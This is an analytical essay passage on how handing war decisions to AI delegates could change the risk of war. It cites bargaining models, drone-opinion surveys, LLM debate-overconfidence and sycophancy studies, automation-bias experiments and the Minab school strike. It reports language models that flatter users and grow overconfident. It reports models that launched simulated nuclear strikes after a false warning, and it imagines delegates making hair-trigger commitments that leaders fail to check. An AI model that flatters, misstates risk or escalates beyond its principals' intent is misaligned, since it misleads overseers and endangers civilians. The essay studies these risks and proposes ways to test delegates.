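A weapon that favours the attacker is dangerous whether humans or AI delegates control it. With a first-strike advantage of 0.3, human leaders have as much reason to fight as delegates do. Delegation adds to the danger only if delegates find opportunities to gain by striking first more often than people do, are more confident in them, or act on them more readily.

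AI delegates would probably find more opportunities to gain by striking first than human staffs do. Suppose A and B are rivals, and B's radars go down for 40 minutes, during which an attack would raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. A human staff that needs two days to plan an attack can't use the opening, and may never notice it. A delegate that watches constantly and has fast weapons ready could attack in time. The first-strike advantage between delegates may therefore depend on how vulnerable the other side is in its worst 40 minutes of the year, rather than in something closer to an ordinary week, as it does between human staffs.

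Delegates may also be more willing than human leaders to strike first. Human leaders have seldom gone to war because they feared an imminent attack. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three such wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Because these wars are so rare, delegates could hardly prevent many of them but could easily start more.

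People may hold back from striking first partly for moral or political reasons. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise air strike on Cuba because it would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. A delegate would share this reluctance only if it had learned that its principal felt it. Most of the language models in Chupilkin's simple games showed little such reluctance.

The opposing argument is that a well-calibrated delegate would see how uncertain a disarming strike is. Suppose B has 50 mobile launchers with one missile each, and A has a 95% chance of destroying any one of them. If the attempts are independent, A has only an 8% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99% raises the chance of destroying them all to 61%. Suppose also that each surviving missile would do damage worth ten times the disputed land, and that victory would give A the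 40% of the land it doesn't already hold. Even with a 99.9% chance against each launcher, an average of 0.05 missiles would survive and do damage worth 50% of the land. That is more than A would gain, so the strike isn't worth it. No one can check the 99.9% figure in advance, because a realistic test would require attacking B.

This reasoning protects B much less in a crisis. If A's delegate thinks B may be about to fire all 50 missiles, it will compare the damage from all 50 with the damage from the few that would survive a first strike. At 95% accuracy it expects 2.5 to survive, so it does better to strike if it puts the chance of B's attack above 5%. At 99% accuracy the threshold falls to 1%. These figures assume that every missile does equal damage. If the first few do the most, the thresholds are higher. Even a well-calibrated delegate could strike, because an accurate estimate of the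 chance of attack can still exceed the threshold.

B also can't see how accurate A's delegate believes it is. If B fears the delegate has found most of its launchers, B may send them out of their bases and prepare them to fire at short notice. A's delegate will notice the launchers moving and have to decide whether B is protecting its missiles or getting ready to use them.

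## The human checks that delegation removes

If A's leaders decided to strike first, people further down the chain of command could still refuse. In June 1999 about 200 Russian soldiers reached the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO's troops did. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted to block the runways to stop Russia from flying in more. Mike Jackson, the British general in command on the ground, told Clark he would not start a third world war for him, and Jackson's refusal stood.

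A faithful delegate in Jackson's position might also have refused if it judged that the NATO governments didn't want to risk fighting Russia, but it would have obeyed an order they had considered carefully and meant.

Several people can also catch a mistake that one would miss. Suppose an order to attack passes through five officers, and each would independently refuse a reckless order 20% of the time. Then 33% of reckless orders get through. If five copies of one delegate replace the officers, with the same 20% refusal rate but all reaching the same judgement, 80% get through. Real officers are less independent than this, because armies select and train them to obey. Officers will also block some justified orders. If each wrongly refuses 5% of those, 23% are blocked, and a rival may count on such refusals.

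### From the cabinet to the public

Advisers can object before anyone gives an order. A delegate could do this too, perhaps more frankly, because it has no career to protect. But a human adviser can also resign in protest, as the British minister Robin Cook did in March 2003 over the coming invasion of Iraq. Cook's resignation didn't stop the war, but it showed the public that someone who had seen the intelligence was not convinced.

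Advisers also leave minutes and other documents, which investigators use to hold officials to account after an unjust war. Sarah Logan makes this point in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, which Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce in *Computer says, “war”*. A delegate could log everything it did, but investigators might not be able to tell from a log of its outputs why it chose war. Erskine and Miller also expect rival agencies to build their own AI systems, which may give leaders conflicting advice. They see this as a problem, but a second system that disagrees could partly replace a dissenting adviser.

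Petrov's case suggests that officers who delay can matter as much as those who refuse. Ashley Deeks, another contributor to the special issue, imagines autonomous underwater vehicles that start a war partly because one of them can't recognise a warning shot. A human captain would probably have recognised it and had time to turn away.

Legislatures can withhold consent. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria. President Obama then asked Congress to approve American strikes, which never took place. But in 2011 his administration had argued that the legal time limit on unauthorised hostilities didn't apply to the air campaign in Libya, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. A government that fought entirely with machines could make this argument about much larger wars.

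Delegation could also strengthen this check. A government could build a delegate that could not attack without a code held by the legislature, and the delegate would follow that rule more strictly than some presidents have. But the leader who wants the war would have to accept this design beforehand.

People ordered to fight can refuse to go. When Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Replacing soldiers with robots removes this check, but taxpayers may still object to a long war because they have to pay for the robots.

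The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. If that pattern held elsewhere, a government that used machines to cut its casualties from 10,000 to 100 would keep about 30 points of support it would otherwise lose.

### When a leader gains from war

All these checks make war worse for the leader who orders it. In the border dispute, if each country would lose 0.1 from war but its leader would feel a loss of only 0.02, the bargaining range is narrow, from 0.58 to 0.62.

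Now suppose A's leader also expects a war to win the next election, and values this as much as 0.05 of the land. The leader will refuse any share below 0.63, but B's leader will concede no more than 0.62. No deal is left, although a war would still destroy 0.2 between the two countries. In general, if *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub> are the leaders' private gains from war and *k*<sub>A</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub> are the costs they feel, a deal exists only if

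*g*<sub>A</sub> + *g*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>.

If both leaders felt their country's full cost of war, their private gains would have to exceed 0.2 to rule out a deal. When each leader feels a cost of only 0.02, gains above 0.04 are enough. The less of the cost leaders feel, the more easily a minor political motive can cause a war.

The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether the delegate serves the country or its leader. A delegate loyal to the whole country would count the full 0.1 and ignore the election, while one loyal to the leader would help the leader start the war. Unlike a general, it would have no other loyalty to hold it back.

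### Drones and support for force

Most of the evidence on whether safer weapons make people more willing to fight is about drones flown remotely by human pilots, so it shows what happens when soldiers are out of danger but not when machines make the decisions.

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, asked 78 staff and students at two US Air Force colleges about a mission to destroy a rival's chemical weapons plant. Every scenario gave the mission a moderate chance of success and the rival a 50% chance of attacking the American forces. The scenarios differed only in whether the mission used ground troops, a crewed bomber or drones. In a separate survey, 1,609 American adults said whether they approved of a similar mission, with either a low or a high chance of success.

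| Forces used | Officers who would launch | Public approval, low chance of success | Public approval, high chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 15.6% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 20.3% | 61.3% |
| Drones | 63% | 40.1% | 77.1% |

The officers' results come from groups of only 25 to 27 people, but the difference between ground troops and drones is very large. Among the public, switching from ground troops to drones raised approval by about 24 points. A better chance of success raised it by 37 to 41 points, so AI that made victory more likely might increase public support for war even if just as many soldiers were at risk.

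In a wargame with 28 current and former military personnel, Lin-Greenberg had seven teams choose between a drone and a crewed plane for a reconnaissance flight. Six sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. One officer joked that there is no one to send a condolence letter to if a drone is shot down.

Other experiments found weaker effects. Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* describes the effects on American opinion as important but nuanced. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) suspected that people infer things about a conflict from the choice of drones, for instance that it is too dangerous for soldiers. They adapted Walsh and Schulzke's design so that participants believed the weather had determined the choice. In these three experiments, participants were no more supportive of drone strikes than of attacks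 by ground troops.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, combined a survey in Russia with a game-theoretic model of two major powers in conflict over a third country. In the survey, robots had no significant effect on public support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects was certain. The lower cost and higher benefits fit the inequality above. A better chance of success would only move the bargaining range in Fearon's model, so it should cause a war mainly when the rival has not noticed the change or expects more to come.

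The public may also object to a war for reasons other than its own side's deaths. In a survey experiment described in The American Prospect, possible civilian casualties reduced support for force more than possible military casualties did, although the participants were not a random sample. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a 2026 experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, though Chinese participants were more supportive overall. Delegation would weaken these objections only if it also hid civilian deaths or made them rarer.

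### After the first loss

Machines may make states quicker to use force but slower to retaliate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Lin-Greenberg concludes from such cases and the experiments that drones lead to more clashes but make each one less likely to escalate.

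Whether machines raise the total number of wars depends on how many more clashes they cause and how much they reduce the chance that each clash becomes a war. Suppose a rivalry has one clash a year with a 5% chance of becoming a war. If machines triple the number of clashes and cut that chance to 1%, the expected number of wars falls from 0.05 a year to 0.03. If they cut the chance only to 2%, the number rises to 0.06. Members of four of Lin-Greenberg's seven teams also expected a rival to be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed plane, as happened in RAND's wargame.

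### The political price of backing down

Voters can prevent wars by making a leader's threats believable. *Audience costs* are the political damage that leaders suffer at home if they make a public threat and then back down. Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs help a rival tell real threats from bluffs.

Suppose B's leader can keep an extra 0.2 of the land by making a public threat, if A gives way. A gives way half the time. When A stands firm, a leader who was bluffing backs down and loses the equivalent of *a* at the next election. Bluffing pays only if

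0.5 × 0.2 > 0.5 × *a*,

so a leader who would lose more than 0.2 won't bluff, and A can take the threat seriously. If blaming a machine lowers the price from 0.25 to 0.05, bluffing becomes worthwhile and A can no longer rely on the threat.

Michael Tomz measured audience costs in a survey experiment in 2007. Some Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty was smaller when the president explained that new information had changed the decision. A leader with an AI delegate could offer this excuse in almost any crisis, since the delegate would always have a newer assessment.

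Voters might reject the excuse because the leader chose to rely on the machine, but none of these experiments tested that. In the special issue, Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body whose members would take responsibility for decisions that nobody can otherwise attribute to a person. Erskine and Miller present the body as a matter of accountability, but it could also preserve audience costs if voters knew whom to blame.

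Some historians and political scientists doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises, partly because leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to leave a way out. If these scholars are right, delegation would remove only a weak check. A leader who can blame a machine may also find it easier to retreat from a foolish threat, which would prevent some wars.

Risking soldiers' lives can also make a promise more believable. Schelling pointed out that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but its soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. A garrison of robots would not have had the same effect. But a state that loses little by fighting has less need to prove that it is willing to fight. A RAND dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning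 and make mobilisation cheaper, so that rivals will believe its commitments to other countries.

### Humans who wanted war

People in a position to stop a war have sometimes started one. In September 1931 officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region without their government's approval. Obedient AI delegates would not have acted without that approval.

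The public can be more warlike than military officers. Lin-Greenberg also asked 303 American adults whether they would launch the attack on the chemical weapons plant. Of those offered ground troops, 61% would have launched it, compared with 8% of the officers. Drones made no significant difference to the public's answers. The adults came from an online panel and would not have had to carry out the mission, so the gap may overstate the real difference.

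Unpopular leaders may also hope that a war will unite the country. Argentina's military government faced protests and an economic crisis when it invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Crowds cheered the invasion, but Argentina lost the war within three months and the president fell from power. A faithful AI delegate would not remove this motive. If machines did the fighting, the leader might go to war more readily, since a defeat would kill fewer of the country's own soldiers.

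### Six routes from AI to war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 2025), includes the possibility that AI might reduce the human and material losses from aggression, according to a summary by RAND, where all four work. AI might also give one state an advantage that tempts it to attack, or lead a rival to attack before it falls behind. It might cause so much social upheaval that leaders look for an enemy abroad, take military action by accident, or give leaders bad or overly hawkish advice.

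Burdette and colleagues think all six are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the remaining danger.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could not rely on destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons first. A leader who sends only robots into such a war could still lose a capital city, so nuclear deterrence still restrains that leader. War that doesn't risk the attacker's soldiers is a greater danger to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

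The other restraints that Burdette and colleagues count on are less reassuring when both rivals have delegated their decisions. One is human oversight, which full delegation would largely remove. Another is leaders' preference for managing crises, which delegates would share only if they had learned it from their principals.

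## Overconfident delegates and the risks their principals take

A government that gives up its human checks has to trust its delegate's judgement. Jesse Clifton and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued online about how badly that trust could be misplaced if the delegate stayed loyal.

Christiano accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it much harder to see how such advisers could lead them into a disaster nobody expected.

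Clifton described one way that overconfidence in AI delegates could lead to war. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are very good at them. The systems make *hair-trigger commitments*, which are threats to attack automatically if the rival crosses some line. The systems tell their leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. When the rival crosses a line, the leaders don't stop the fighting, either because it moves too fast or because they decide that the systems are still better placed to run the war.

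Christiano replied that if leaders let an AI launch nuclear weapons without their direction, he would expect it "to not be awful at forecasting that risk". Bargaining might still fail, but the AI should have told its leaders the odds. Clifton was less sure. Governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before, and leaders who see AI outperform people at many tasks may assume it also bargains better, especially if competition leaves them little time to check.

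Christiano is right only if the abilities that persuade leaders to hand over control come with the ability to forecast failure, and leaders listen to the forecasts. War would still be possible, since a government could make a threat even after being told it carried a 3% risk of war. Clifton's scenario requires a delegate that bargains badly without knowing it and a government that also fails to notice. Several things would have to go wrong at once, but they could have the same cause, since nobody gets much practice at bargaining or forecasting in nuclear crises.

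### Two debaters who both expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested how confident language models are when they face an opponent. Ten models debated six policy questions in pairs. Each model made three speeches and rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each one. Only one side can win a debate, so the ratings should average 50.

The table gives the average confidence in four versions of the experiment, with 60 debates in each. The last column gives the two sides' combined over-optimism, which is the sum of their estimates minus 1.

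| Version | After the first speech | After the last speech | Combined over-optimism at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| A model against itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.50 |
| The same, with each side's estimates visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| A model against itself, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.14 |

In the border dispute, A and B can still find a deal if their combined over-optimism is no more than 0.2. If their delegates were as confident as these debaters, a deal would be possible only in the last version.

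The models on both sides grew more confident even when they could see each other's estimates, by about as much as when the estimates were hidden. Two rational sides that can see each other's confidence should instead move towards agreement. If delegates behave like these models in a crisis, seeing that a rival is ready to fight won't make them doubt their own chances.

A debate may exaggerate the problem, because arguing for one side can make anyone overrate it. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study of human college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. NATO officials, as described earlier, are badly overconfident too. The models tested, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now. But the larger models and those with better benchmark scores were no better calibrated than the rest, which counts against the idea that calibration improves with general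 ability.

Five leading models were also overconfident when forecasting without an opponent. In December 2025, Lukas Nel gave them 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Only one model forecast better than someone who knew only how often such questions turn out "yes".

Some of this overconfidence can probably be fixed. According to research that Prasad and Nguyen cite, models are fairly well calibrated before the training on human ratings that turns them into chatbots, and that training makes their calibration worse. A government could train its delegate to forecast well instead. But training can't easily improve some judgements, such as whether a rival's move was an accident, which the models in Payne's simulated crises got wrong.

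### Whether the principal would notice

An overconfident delegate does less harm if its principal questions its advice. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes principals less likely to do so.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants made a first choice, received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Many political leaders probably belong to the middle group.

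Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong about the easier aircraft, which participants could identify for themselves, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the young civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

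The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). The young civilians responded almost equally to both descriptions.

Training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the experiment can't establish this, because West Point chooses its students and the two surveys took place three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. The exercise, which used pictures of aircraft, also lacked the pressure of a crisis.

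Another survey experiment came closer to Stanislav Petrov's situation. In each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, 113 people had under two minutes to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They saw 25 warning indicators each time, and some also saw an AI's risk assessment. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

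| What participants had seen before the last crisis | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI advice at any point | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| An AI that had clearly failed once | 9.1% |

The groups were small (the 31.4% is only about 11 people), and most participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a general who had been right four times. Still, the result fits Clifton's story, because a few successes were enough to make some people follow the AI against the evidence.

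People can also err by ignoring a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mostly because they overrated their own judgement, and also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement was for the AI to decide the cases it was confident about and for people to decide the rest. A government that copied this arrangement with an overconfident delegate would send too few decisions to its officials.

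### Advice that pleases

An adviser can also mislead a principal by agreeing too readily. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

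These were quarrels between private individuals, and a president has other advisers. But flattering delegates could easily do more damage in a dispute between states, because each government's delegate would tell it that its demands were fair and that the other side was unreasonable.

A leader can also get a flattering estimate by listening to the most hopeful of several advisers, even if none of them means to flatter. Suppose A's leader asks five AI advisers about the chance of winning a war. Each is right on average, but their independent estimates typically miss by about 0.1 in either direction. The highest of the five will be about 0.12 too high on average. If A and B each follow their most hopeful adviser, their combined over-optimism will average about 0.23, more than enough to rule out a deal in the border dispute. If each leader took the average of the five estimates, this bias would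 disappear.

Choosing delegates by their results can have the same effect. Suppose one delegate wins larger concessions than its competitors by making threats that each carry a 5% risk of war. It has about a 60% chance of getting through ten standoffs without a war. If it does, a government comparing records would see only that this delegate had won more.

### More confrontations at lower risk

Even a delegate with perfect judgement could lead to more wars if its principal responds to the lower risk of each confrontation by entering more of them. Drones might have the same effect. Suppose A enters ten confrontations with B in a decade, each with a 4% chance of war, and then gets a delegate that halves that chance. If A now enters thirty a decade, the expected number of wars rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

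A's government might have good reasons for this. Suppose that in each of ten disputes A could gain something worth 5% of what it would lose in a war, and in each of the other twenty only 3%. A should contest only the first ten if contesting a dispute carries a 4% risk of war, but all thirty if the risk is 2%.

| A's situation | Confrontations | Expected wars | A's expected gain, as a share of the cost of a war |
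|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate, 4% risk | 10 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Delegate that lowers the risk to 2% | 30 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Delegate that wrongly believes the risk is 2% | 30 | 1.2 | −10% |

In the second row, A is much better off even though there are more wars, partly because the calculation leaves out B's losses from them. In the last row, the delegate has not made confrontations any safer, but A believes the delegate and enters the extra twenty. The expected number of wars triples, and A's gain becomes a loss.

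Some evidence from other fields suggests that people offset safety improvements by taking more risks. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet. The drivers with these brakes took more risks and had about as many accidents as the others. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether seat belts also make people drive more dangerously, but later studies mostly found that any such effect was small compared with the lives saved.

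Delegating to a machine may itself also weaken restraint. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. The experiment measured cheating, not risk-taking, but a leader could use a vague goal in the same way, by asking a delegate to be "firm" without ordering a dangerous threat.

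The closest military evidence is Lin-Greenberg's finding that officers were far more willing to launch a mission with drones than with ground troops. But the drones protected soldiers and did not make war less likely. I know of no experiment that counts how many crises people enter when they are given a delegate that actually lowers the risk of war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved.

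Palantir's Maven Smart System software helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It combines intelligence, can suggest targets, and lets officers plan a strike in minutes, which used to take hours or days. O'Connor cites press reports, based on US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different account, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably long been on an American target list. Human analysts missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database, and overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. AI might well have caught the mistake, since even a search of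 Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Later reports also describe failures by people. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with American attacks in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021.

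In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't check either account.

If Albergotti's sources are right, the false information came from people, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. The software could still have contributed by speeding up the strikes. If one target in 2,000 on a list is really a school or hospital, and nobody rechecks the list, hitting 13,000 targets in a month will produce six or seven such disasters.

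Minab is weaker evidence about the decision to go to war, because American and Israeli leaders had already made that decision when officers were choosing targets.

### Testing a delegate before trusting it

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whoever made the decision. The American military may not have the records to do this. A spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm.

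Good records would help less with wars, because wars are rare. Suppose A's delegate puts the risk of war at 2% per crisis and a critic thinks it is 4%. Thirty crises then pass without a war. The chance of this was 55% if the delegate is right and 29% if the critic is, so it is only weak evidence for the delegate's figure. It would take about 145 peaceful crises in a row to favour that figure by 20 to 1.

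A government could score its delegate on smaller predictions that resolve quickly, but it would have to assume that accuracy on those predictions carries over to a nuclear crisis, which is the kind of inference Clifton warned about.

A could check for overconfidence by having a separate system, which takes no part in the negotiations, estimate the risk of each threat before the government approves it. The debate experiment suggests that even a simple outside figure can reduce overconfidence considerably. When models knew at the start that their chance of winning was 50%, their final estimates were 57% instead of 75%.

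If a government uses a second AI system to check its delegate's warning, that system should make its own estimate before it sees the delegate's. The Petrov-style experiment also tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the last crisis. After the reliable AI's false warning, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. A government that asked such a model to review a warning could easily mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

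A delegate's supervisors should also see it fail in exercises, since a single failure led participants in that experiment to recheck the evidence. But officers who see too many staged failures might learn to ignore correct warnings, as the warship's crew did in 1988.

A can use simulated crises to make up for the shortage of real ones. If A's delegate faces an imitation of B's delegate 5,000 times, a 2% risk should produce about 100 wars and a 4% risk about 200, so A can easily tell the two risks apart. But the results depend on how accurate the imitation is, since a delegate may behave differently with an unfamiliar rival, as the pricing programs did. A should therefore test its delegate against many different opponents, including some that are tougher or more erratic than it expects B to be.

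Clifton replied to Christiano that if leaders do turn out to be good judges of how their systems handle conflict, that may be only because researchers have already built realistic simulations and spent enough time using them. A government racing its rival would be tempted to deploy its delegate before that research was finished.
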